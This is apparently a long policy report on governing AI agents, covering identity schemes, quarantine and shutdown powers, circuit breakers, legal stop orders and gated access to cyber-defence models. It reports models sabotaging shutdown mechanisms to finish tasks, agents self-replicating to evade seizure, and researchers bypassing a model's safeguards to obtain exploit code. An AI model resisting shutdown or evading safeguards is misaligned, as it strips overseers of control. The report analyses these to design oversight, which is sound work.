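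The rule has started with a narrower scope than planned. Google (2025) intended it to cover every app on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. It took effect in those countries on 30 September, but only for seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Simons (2026) reports in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the worldwide expansion will begin with the same seven stores in January 2027 and reach all other sources over several months. It is too early to measure any effect on malware.

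Google has also made exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Phone owners can still install unregistered apps if they change a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. The delay is a sensible defence against scammers who talk victims through an installation by phone, because few can keep up the pressure for a whole day. The wait doesn't apply to installations through ADB, a developer tool that normally runs on a connected computer (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

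More than 99% of Android installs already come from registered apps. But an app with 200 users barely changes that percentage, so the figure is a poor guide to how many small developers the rule will affect.

The best-known critic is F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps. Its team inspects each app's source code, builds the app from that code and usually signs it with F-Droid's own key. F-Droid objects that it can't make thousands of independent developers register with Google. It also refuses to register their apps in its own name, because that would take the exclusive right to distribute the apps away from the developers. Google has since published a guide for open-source stores and announced in June that it plans a tool to let stores register apps with a developer's permission. This should help with developers who cooperate, but not with those who refuse to deal with Google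 or can no longer be reached.

F-Droid also argues that the rule is unnecessary because Google's Play Protect already scans phones and disables malicious apps, wherever they came from. Google argues that identification stops criminals from simply coming back after they are detected. How well it does this depends on how much a new verified identity costs them, as with the ticket tout who rents a credential.

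In September 2025 F-Droid predicted that the rule would end the project. A year later, it was about to release its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). The rule doesn't yet apply to F-Droid's store, so this doesn't refute the prediction. The exceptions may be enough to save F-Droid, but Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, points out that the 24-hour procedure runs through Google Play Services, so Google could tighten or remove the procedure without updating the operating system.

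People who want to avoid Google's decision altogether can replace the software on their phone. Holwerda (2026) reports in *LineageOS and Android’s upcoming developer verification* that LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, is unaffected. Few people will go to that trouble for one app. Holwerda quotes the project's comment that fraud can be a real problem and the restriction of developers can also be a convenient side effect of fighting it this way, though the project says it doesn't know Google's internal reasoning.

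### The free certificate that every website needs

A website needs a certificate before a browser will open an encrypted connection to it without a warning. The certificate links the site's domain to a public key, so that someone on the same café Wi-Fi can't read or alter the traffic between the visitor and the site. Ten years ago most sites that wanted a certificate had to buy it from a company and install it by hand, so a browser that required one from every site would have burdened small sites with that expense and work.

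Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that began in 2015, made certificates free and removed most of the work of getting one. The website's software asks for a certificate, and Let's Encrypt tells it to put a particular code on the site or in the domain's records. If the code appears there, the requester must control the domain, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The software can renew it the same way, so nobody has to fill in a form or show a passport.

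When Let's Encrypt started, browsers loaded 39% of pages over encrypted connections. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) puts the share at over 95% in many parts of the world but says Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit. Among Firefox users worldwide, the share is about 80%, according to figures that Willison (2025) quotes. Most of the growth had come by late 2022, for which Tech Newsday's *Let’s Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* gives a figure of 82%.

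Web encryption is the clearest success of the four identity rules, but it also addressed an easier threat. It protects people from eavesdroppers between them and a site. It doesn't protect them from a dishonest site, and a fraudster who controls a domain can get a certificate as easily as a hospital can.

The market for certificates is nonetheless highly concentrated. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) attributes 54.5% of web certificates to Let's Encrypt, 13.5% to Google, 11.2% to Sectigo and 9.2% to Amazon. The Herfindahl index is about 3,400, roughly that of a market split equally among three issuers. Yet Let's Encrypt has little power over websites, because a site it refused could get a free certificate elsewhere. But if Let's Encrypt failed for long, hundreds of millions of sites would have to switch issuers before their certificates expired.

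The makers of browsers and operating systems have more power. Each keeps a list of issuers that its software accepts, and visitors see a warning if a site's issuer isn't on the list. Let's Encrypt could help small sites only because Microsoft, Google, Apple, Mozilla and others accepted it. If they dropped an issuer, all its customers would have to switch to another, which they could do in an afternoon. The issuer would probably go out of business, because hardly anyone uses other browsers.

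### Why the results differ

The tests of discretion, exit and contest give different results for the four rules.

| Rule | Discretion | Exit | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's rules for senders | Google writes and updates them | None for a sender who has to reach Gmail users | Error codes explain many failures, but Google decides |
| FCC database | The FCC has to follow published rules | None for a company that carries calls in the US | Warnings, time to correct a filing, and the courts |
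| Android verification | Google writes the rules and can change the exceptions | ADB, the 24-hour procedure or a phone without Google's services | Google decides, unless a court or regulator intervenes |
| Web certificates | Little for issuers, much more for browser makers | Easy between issuers, hard between browsers | Websites rarely need it, but a rejected issuer depends on the browser makers |

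Market share would have predicted these results poorly. Let's Encrypt issues more than half of all certificates but can exclude hardly anyone, while Google hosts the mail of about a fifth of popular domains and can get senders worldwide to change their settings.

What the rule checks seems to matter more. Let's Encrypt has almost nothing to decide, because software can verify that an applicant controls a domain. SPF and DKIM checks are similarly mechanical, but Google also has to judge whether mail is unwanted, and the FCC has to judge whether a company's filing is adequate. These judgements give the enforcers some discretion, but removing either would weaken the defence.

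It also matters whether someone else can grant the same permission. A website can choose among several free issuers, but a phone company must go to the FCC and an Android developer must go to Google. The FCC's monopoly is easier to accept because the agency is limited by public law and doesn't sell phone service. Google runs the largest Android app store, so it may gain when other stores become less convenient, even if its real reason for the rule is security.

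Exemptions protected many small participants. A club that emails its 300 members falls below Gmail's threshold and avoids most of the requirements, and Android's 50-device limit suits a student's first app. These limits help less when a small project becomes popular, because it then has to accept the full rule or stop growing. The FCC's filing duty applied to small phone companies too, and many of them lost their access.

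Four cases are too few to tell how much each of these features contributed. The cases also differ in how hard the threat was to stop. Let's Encrypt might have needed far more discretion if its job had been to keep fraudsters off the web.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

A free, automatic issuer for agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, would face that problem. It could give a hobbyist running an agent at home a name that websites recognise. But most website operators want to know whether an agent will behave well, and an automatic domain check cannot establish that. Somebody would still have to judge agents' behaviour, and would gain discretion by doing so.

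It is also easier to tell who is responsible for an app's behavior than for an agent's. An app's code stays the same until the next update, so if the app steals passwords, its developer is a natural suspect. An agent's behavior depends on its user's instructions and on the pages it reads. If it starts spamming a forum, the fault may lie with the agent company, the user or a stranger who hid instructions in a web page, and a register of agent companies would identify only the company.

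Mailbox providers and phone companies have a commercial reason to limit false positives, because their customers complain when a wanted message or call doesn't arrive. Many websites also have a commercial reason to admit agents that bring them business. But a shop with its own assistant may profit from turning away a rival's agent, as Amazon might. A rule that worked fairly well for email could therefore lead to more exclusion when such shops enforce it against agents.

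Earlier enforcers also had more time. The FCC could warn phone companies for months before it disconnected them, and a slow decision meant more unwanted calls. An agent that has broken into a hospital's computers can do serious damage within minutes. Enforcers may have to stop its operator before anyone can hear an objection, so the FCC's warnings and long deadlines are harder to copy.

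## Quarantine and shutdown powers

Defenders who have only minutes to act often won't know whose agent they are stopping. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Few people would have wanted Hugging Face to wait, but it was defending its own systems. A cloud host or government that stops somebody else's agent is exercising power over other people, and that needs more justification.

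### What quarantine does

Quarantine, or cutting off a running agent, is easy to confuse with other measures. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book appointments, and its staff suspect an attacker has hijacked the agent. If a nearby clinic blocks the agent from its systems, the clinic is safe, but the agent keeps running and can connect to other systems. If the hospital revokes the credential that gives access to its patient records, the agent may still be able to send email with another credential. Revoking all the agent's credentials comes close to quarantine, but the agent can continue any work that doesn't require them.

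A developer that recalls a model stops every agent that depends on it, including those nobody suspects of causing harm. For example, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026 because a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company couldn't sort its users by nationality. A ban makes it illegal to sell or use a product, but copies keep running until their owners comply or someone enforces the ban. Quarantine can be much narrower, stopping one hospital's agent while everyone else's keep running.

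In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common vocabulary for such measures within one organisation's deployment. In their draft, a "sandboxed" agent works with reduced permissions, a "paused" one accepts no new work, and a "quarantined" one is isolated after anomalous behaviour. A hijacked agent might report that it is fine, so a label from a human operator or from monitoring software overrides the agent's own report. Other programs can then stop sending the agent work.

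Anyone allowed to set that label can therefore stop an agent from working anywhere in the deployment. The draft limits this power somewhat by having the system record who set each label. An employer needs this control over its own agents. But if many companies shared their labels, a mistaken label from one could affect the agent at the others, much like an entry on a shared blocklist.

### Who can cut off an agent, and what they miss

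An agent's model and the program that carries out the model's instructions often run on different companies' servers, so a single company may be unable to stop the whole agent. Perez lists six places to intervene, from the model to the power supply, and finds that intervening at any one of them leaves something running or undone. The table arranges these interventions by who can carry them out.

| Who acts | What they can cut off | What they may miss |
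|---|---|---|
| Platform | The agent's account and its requests to that platform | The agent itself, which can go to other sites |
| Model provider | The agent's access to the provider's model | Instructions the program has already received, and agents that switch to another model |
| Cloud host | The server that runs the program | Copies elsewhere, and tasks the agent has passed to other services |
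| Domain registry | A web address that the agent or its controller relies on | Agents that use a network address directly or move to a new domain |
| State | Companies and equipment within its legal reach | Machines abroad, and machines it can't find |

None of these measures can reverse an email or payment that an agent has already sent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the agent may have delegated parts of its task to other agents. Whoever stops it needs a reliable record of that delegation, or the other agents will keep working.

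Identity requirements can strengthen some of these powers. If a registry suspends an agent company's domain, sites can no longer fetch the public key they use to check the company's Web Bot Auth signatures. Once their stored copies of the key expire, sites that require signatures will reject the company's agents, even though the agents are still running. A suspension therefore does more damage as more sites require signatures.

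An agent that a hobbyist runs at home on an open-weight model is much harder to shut down, because no model provider or cloud host can cut it off. Platforms can block it one by one, and the internet provider can disconnect the house, but that also cuts off everyone else who lives there. The state can seize the computer if it knows where to look and has legal grounds, but an agent that had copied itself onto strangers' computers could survive the seizure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research published by Anthropic in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

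Some researchers want to build shutdown powers into hardware. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. He means the specialised chips that run frontier models, so hobbyists' computers would probably be unaffected. Extending the requirement to ordinary computers would close that gap, but it would also let whoever renews the authorisations switch off millions of machines whose owners have done nothing wrong.

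Until then, quarantine works best against people who use well-known models on rented servers under their own names. A careful attacker can avoid most of the operators of these models and servers, but a legitimate business usually depends on several.

Operators also need controls that the agent cannot disable. In experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. He cautions that the experiments were artificial and show only that such behaviour is possible. They are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's cooperation. Blycha and colleagues report that a platform launched by the chipmaker NVIDIA in September 2026 can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its isolated environment.

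### Circuit breakers that tighten in steps

A stock exchange can halt trading for a while when prices move too violently. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose similar circuit breakers for a controlled market in which large numbers of agents trade and delegate work to each other. They would work as follows:

1. Software monitors the market for signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an abnormal share of resources.
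2. If an indicator crosses a threshold, the system makes transactions more expensive or limits how many requests particular agents can make.
3. If the danger is more serious, it can pause all non-essential activity in the whole market.
4. A halt automatically sends the case for analysis.
5. Full operation resumes once somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

Other measures target particular agents or groups of agents. If a group's capabilities suddenly exceed a set limit, the system could quarantine the group and restrict its computing power. If an agent breaks the market's trust, the operator could revoke its identity credentials and freeze the assets it deposited as security.

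The early steps do little harm if they are applied by mistake. If the hospital's agent suddenly sends ten times its usual number of messages, a rate limit slows it down while somebody checks, and patients still get their appointments. But an attacker who knows the thresholds can stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents. In practice, this also hides them from the agents' principals, who will struggle to show that the operator misapplied a rule they can't learn. The operator could reduce this problem by publishing the possible measures and how to challenge them, while showing the exact thresholds only to an independent reviewer.

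The system-wide pause gives its operator far more power. Somebody has to decide which activity is "non-essential", and that decision might benefit a competitor. An attacker could also flood the market with transactions to trigger a pause, stopping agents that no direct attack could reach.

The proposal assumes a market that can be paused because, unlike the open internet, it has controlled entrances and a central directory that links each agent to a legal owner. If such a market became the normal place for agents to do business, whoever ran its directory and circuit breakers would control access for all of them.

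### How small a suspicion is enough?

Suppose an operator thinks that an agent is harmful with probability *p*. If it is harmful and the operator leaves it running, it will do harm *H*. If it is harmless and the operator stops it, the mistake costs *C*. The expected harm from leaving it alone is *pH*, and the expected cost of a wrongful stop is (1 − *p*)*C*. The operator should act when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

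or, after rearranging, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

| Harm if left running (*H*) | Cost of a wrongful stop (*C*) | Stop the agent above this probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 33% |

With *H* = 100 and *C* = 1, a 1% suspicion is just enough to justify stopping an agent. If the operator's estimates are accurate, 99 of every 100 agents it stops at that level of suspicion are harmless. This can still be the right policy, just as it makes sense to leave a building when the fire alarm rings even if most alarms are false.

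However, the operator usually supplies the estimates. If it raises *H* from 100 to 1,000, it can justify stopping agents with about a tenth as much suspicion. Outsiders will find it hard to prove the figure wrong, because prevented harm leaves no record of its size. The probability *p* often comes from detection software that the agent's principal can't inspect. The principal knows *C* best, but may not hear about the decision until afterwards. Whoever estimates *H* and *p* therefore holds most of the power, even if everyone has agreed to follow the formula.

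Like site owners who choose too strict a screen, operators may ignore losses that fall on others. Suppose a cloud host would bear the full harm of 100 if an attack spread through its network. If it wrongly stopped a customer's agent, the customer would lose 1, but the host would lose only 0.1 in fees. The host does best for itself by stopping agents when it sees a 0.1% chance of an attack, whereas counting everyone's losses would put the threshold at about 1%.

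The formula compares stopping an agent only with doing nothing, but a circuit breaker also allows responses in between, such as a rate limit. Suppose a rate limit prevents 80% of the harm and imposes a loss of only 0.1 on a harmless agent. At a 1% suspicion, a full stop prevents an expected harm of 1 and causes an expected loss of 0.99, for a net gain of 0.01. The rate limit prevents 0.8 and causes a loss of 0.099, for a net gain of about 0.7. A full stop is better only when the suspicion exceeds about 4.3%. An operator that never considers a rate limit will stop many agents it should only have slowed down.

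A rate limit does little, though, against an agent that needs only one request to delete a database. Making the action reversible helps in such cases. Perez suggests the law could require a delay before some actions become final, so that a bank holds a transfer for a while or a company can recover deleted files. If this reduces *H* from 100 to 10, the operator needs a suspicion of about 9% instead of 1% before acting. Backups and delays therefore protect people from overcautious operators as well as from harmful agents.

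Quarantine and shutdown both depend on someone knowing what to look for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the designers of a kill switch must specify in advance which events should trigger it, and that agents often work in situations nobody anticipated. Some actions also leave no safe earlier state to restore.

### Who has the authority to stop an agent?

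Perez, a law professor, thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a system sound too much like an engineering problem. The law must also settle who may stop it, what evidence they need, and whose knowledge counts. The difficulty exists even for an escalator with a marked red button. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of one in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died.

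A train passenger can raise the alarm, but between stations the driver usually decides where to stop, because a smoke-filled train may be more dangerous in a tunnel than at a platform. Stopping an AI agent requires even more coordination, since its model, program and tools may belong to different firms. The agent may also work around the attempt to stop it.

Perez studied what stops harmful AI in practice by having two language models independently classify incidents from a public database, and he settled many of their disagreements himself. Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, 58 came from government agencies, 41 from courts, 34 from platforms and cloud providers, and 32 from automatic cut-offs.

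So far, no single kind of institution has dominated. But the database consists of reported harms and near-harms, so it probably misses many successful stops that nobody reported, and only about a tenth of its incidents involved agents. In 30 of the 35 agent incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, nobody had built the technical means to do it. Companies are now building those means, which could change the balance among institutions.

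Defenders can hinder an attack without anyone in command, as they did with the Conficker worm. From November 2008 the worm spread to large numbers of Windows computers, which looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a coalition, convened by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. They tried to block or register the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. This made the infected computers harder to control but didn't remove the worm from them.

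A participant whom Perez quotes from a later review said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". This protected members from one another, since a registry could refuse a block that it thought would hurt its customers, but a single refusal could leave the worm's creators a way through. The registries could at least work out the worm's coming addresses in advance. Members of a coalition against an agent that changes its methods within minutes would need to agree beforehand what each of them would cut off.

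### Powers over models in Europe and America

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make stopping possible. None of the requirements in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that agents run on. He proposes letting a public agency order the companies that control this infrastructure to interrupt particular agents when serious harm is imminent.

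Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers give the Commission leverage over frontier developers, but a recall is a poor way to quarantine an agent because it affects all of the model's users and takes time.

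Other parts of the EU's AI Act deal more directly with systems in operation. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must build in a stop button or something similar, and organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. However, Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Many agents, perhaps including the hospital's, won't count as high-risk anyway. National authorities enforce most of these rules, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. If one company builds an agent on another's model, both regulators may have partial responsibility for it.

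The Commission may soon test its powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after intrusions by the companies' agents during testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over a model until the most dangerous experiments with it have ended.

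In the United States, Anthropic had been circulating an AI bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

How strict this standard is depends on how judges read it. If they required a catastrophe to be more likely than not, the government would need to show that *p* exceeds 50%. Under the decision rule, that threshold makes sense only if wrongly blocking a model does as much harm as the catastrophe, which is hard to believe. A better argument for a demanding standard is that officials may exaggerate *p* and *H*, and a hearing lets someone else check their estimates before the company suffers. But the developer will often have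 the best evidence about its own model, so the court would also need a way to obtain that evidence.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down its AI after a defined kind of incident. Perez explains that the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a temporary shutdown could last a long time.

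The leaked bill leaves the public at risk while the court decides, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act makes the company and its customers bear the harm of a mistaken order until somebody corrects it. Only the Act's approach could be quick enough for an attack that unfolds in minutes, and even that may be too slow unless private operators have already acted.

### Two takedowns, one of which hit bystanders

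Courts have approved shutdowns of malicious computer networks for years, but their approval has not always protected bystanders. In June 2014 Microsoft asked a US court for control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP. Many people used No-IP's free service to give a home computer or security camera a fixed name on the internet, but criminals also used it to control infected computers. The court granted the request without hearing from No-IP.

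Microsoft meant to block only the malicious names, but its systems failed to handle the legitimate traffic properly. No-IP said millions of its customers' addresses stopped working. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the two companies later settled. No-IP had argued that it would have blocked the abusive names itself if asked.

The US Justice Department and the FBI acted more narrowly in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) whose controllers used it to steal banking details. Investigators obtained warrants for the servers and domain names that controlled the botnet, and a temporary restraining order that let them run a substitute server. When an infected computer in the United States contacted that server, the server sent it a command to stop running the Coreflood program. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server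 had to keep repeating the command. The FBI asked the computers' owners for written consent to remove the program altogether.

A judge approved both operations, so court approval doesn't explain the difference. The Coreflood domains served the botnet, while millions of people with no connection to the criminals also used the No-IP domains. The judge in the No-IP case had also heard only from the company that wanted the domains. An agent service used by thousands of customers resembles No-IP much more than Coreflood, and anyone who asks to shut it down should have to explain why they can't stop individual accounts instead.

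A narrow operation still depends on careful investigation. Perez, who cites the Coreflood order, notes that investigators need time to find the right infrastructure even when a court acts quickly, and the harm may continue in the meantime.

### When a hospital's agent is stopped by mistake

Suppose a surgeon falls ill and the hospital's scheduling agent has to move 300 appointments. It opens hundreds of patient records and sends hundreds of messages within a few minutes. Monitoring software at the cloud host wrongly flags this as data theft and shuts down the agent's server. By then, the agent has told 180 patients that their appointment is cancelled, but only 60 have a new one.

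The host can reasonably act without first consulting the hospital. A thief could have copied the records in the time it takes to reach someone there, and a warning might have prompted the thief to hurry or erase the evidence. But the host should notify the hospital as it acts, and say what it has stopped and why. If the host's customer is the software company that supplies the agent, the notice has to reach both the company and the hospital.

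The scope of a shutdown matters because an abrupt stop can do harm. Perez compares the problem to a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an explosion. Near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters shut down a burning locomotive, which left nothing to supply the train's air brakes. The train later rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The host could have blocked the hospital agent's outgoing messages and its access to records, while letting staff see which patients still needed an appointment.

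The host can't know all this about every customer. A hospital could tell the host in advance which functions must keep working, but an attacker who hijacked the agent would then try to use those functions.

A **time limit** makes the host review its evidence. Suppose each further hour with a hijacked agent would do 100 units of harm. The first hour without the agent does 5 units of harm to the hospital, because staff can work from a printed list. By the tenth hour patients are missing treatment, and another hour does 50. The suspicion needed to justify the stop rises from about 5% to 33%. Evidence that was good enough in the first hour may no longer be, so the stop should end automatically unless the host can show new or stronger evidence.

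Perez would apply similar limits to government orders. Each order would expire after a short period unless renewed. The government would have to state its reasons, identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, and specify what must happen before the agent can run again. Aviation offers a model for setting these restart conditions. After US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they specified the changes each aircraft needed before it could return to service.

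An appeal helps only if somebody decides it within hours. Few judges could examine an agent's logs that quickly, so an independent technical expert on call might do the first review, with a court available later. The expert would need the host's evidence as well as the hospital's explanation, and would have to verify who is asking. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. An attacker could pose as the hospital to get a hijacked agent released, or as the host to get an uncompromised one stopped.

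Compensation is harder to get right because a host that pays nothing for its mistakes has little reason to avoid them, while one that pays for every honest mistake may hesitate to take an agent offline when patients' records really are at risk. The host could pay when it breaks its own rules or keeps the agent offline after the evidence has weakened, and an insurance fund could cover mistakes that were reasonable at the time. Tomašev and colleagues would make agents deposit money before risky tasks and forfeit it for malicious or negligent behaviour. Hosts could pay a similar deposit into the fund.

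The hospital can also prepare for a stop. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide minimum service without AI, for example by keeping enough staff and paper records to decide which patients need care first. If this cuts the harm of a wrongful stop from 50 to 5, the host can safely act on much weaker evidence. But the hospital pays for the preparations while the host gains more freedom to act, so it would be fair to expect something in return, such as a telephone number that reaches someone with the authority to restart the agent. A large hospital can probably negotiate for one, but a small clinic or a hobbyist renting a single server will get it only if the host has to offer it to everyone.

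## Access to the strongest defensive models

A hospital is less likely to need an emergency stop if defenders have used AI models to find and repair flaws in its systems before an attack. But for much of 2026, a small clinic could not simply sign up for the best of these models, because their developers, and later the US government, chose who could use them.

Under gated access, a developer or state decides which defenders may use a model that can find security flaws. Withholding a model entirely leaves everyone outside the company equally without it, while gating gives some outsiders a tool that their competitors and adversaries lack. A developer can also release a model to everyone with safeguards, which are training and filters meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic has done both with the same underlying model, selling it to the public with strong safeguards as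 Claude Fable 5 and giving selected defenders a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.

### How access opened and closed in 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and limited it to a programme for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

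OpenAI had started a different scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. It relaxes a model's safeguards for people who prove their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, according to Willison (2026). On 14 April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, for a smaller group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

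By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with examples. Ordinary GPT-5.5 won't write code that exploits a published flaw, but offers safer help. With Trusted Access it writes the code but won't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try the code on a live website, for people with permission to test the site. OpenAI didn't expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, only more permissive.

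President Trump gave the government a formal role on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified test, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
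- The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days. The final version sets no criteria for choosing partners.

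On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to offer such a model to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong enough.

That release lasted three days. On 12 June Anthropic received the export-control directive that led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The ban covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

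The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

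Access returned in stages. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, reportedly around 100. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Many of Glasswing's partners, including the foreign ones, still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

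By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised to give the government expanded early access to its models, computing power for joint research, and its threat reports before publication. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

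### How much would attackers gain?

The argument for gating has three premises: the model would help attackers, a head start lets defenders repair flaws before attackers find them, and the developer can choose those defenders well.

Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's previous flagship model at turning flaws into attacks. It produced 181 usable attacks from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two for the earlier model, according to *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, on the blog Schneier on Security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that 5 million automated tests had missed, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

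The security researcher Bruce Schneier criticizes Anthropic for publishing successes without the figures needed to judge them. Contractors who reviewed 198 findings agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic did not reveal how often the unfiltered model flagged sound code. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published findings with smaller public models. That weakens the case for restricting access to the model, though less so if Aisle's researchers already knew where to look, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

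The gap between gated and ordinary models can close quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a test in which models try to rediscover known flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos-class model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, more than the 78.3% found by the earlier Mythos 5.1. Once ordinary models are this capable, a developer has to rely on the safeguards in all its products, because restricting one special model no longer contains the danger.

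The attacks the NCSC described in November exploited familiar weaknesses, so most of the attackers probably didn't need a model as strong as Mythos. But gating may be one reason they weren't using one, so the attacks don't show that gating was unnecessary.

### How much can defenders repair in a few months?

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about their first eight weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the number repaired, and Anthropic now considers verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the bottleneck. OpenAI reports that its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by mid-April.

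Suppose defenders know of *F* flaws, repair *r* of them a month, and have *T* months before attackers get an equally good model. When the attackers get it, *F* − *rT* flaws remain unrepaired. The table shows this number for 10,000 known flaws.

| Repairs per month | Left after 6 months | Left after 9 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7,000 | 5,500 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
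| 1,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Defenders who repair 500 flaws a month during a six-month head start would repair 3,000 in total. Doubling either the repair rate or the head start would raise that to 6,000. In practice, defenders can repair the worst flaws first, but new software keeps adding more flaws.

No developer controls the length of the head start, because it ends when somebody else releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, counting from April, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Anthropic found that the Amazon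 exploit did not require Mythos-level ability, so Kimi K2.7's success with it doesn't show that open models had already caught up in June.

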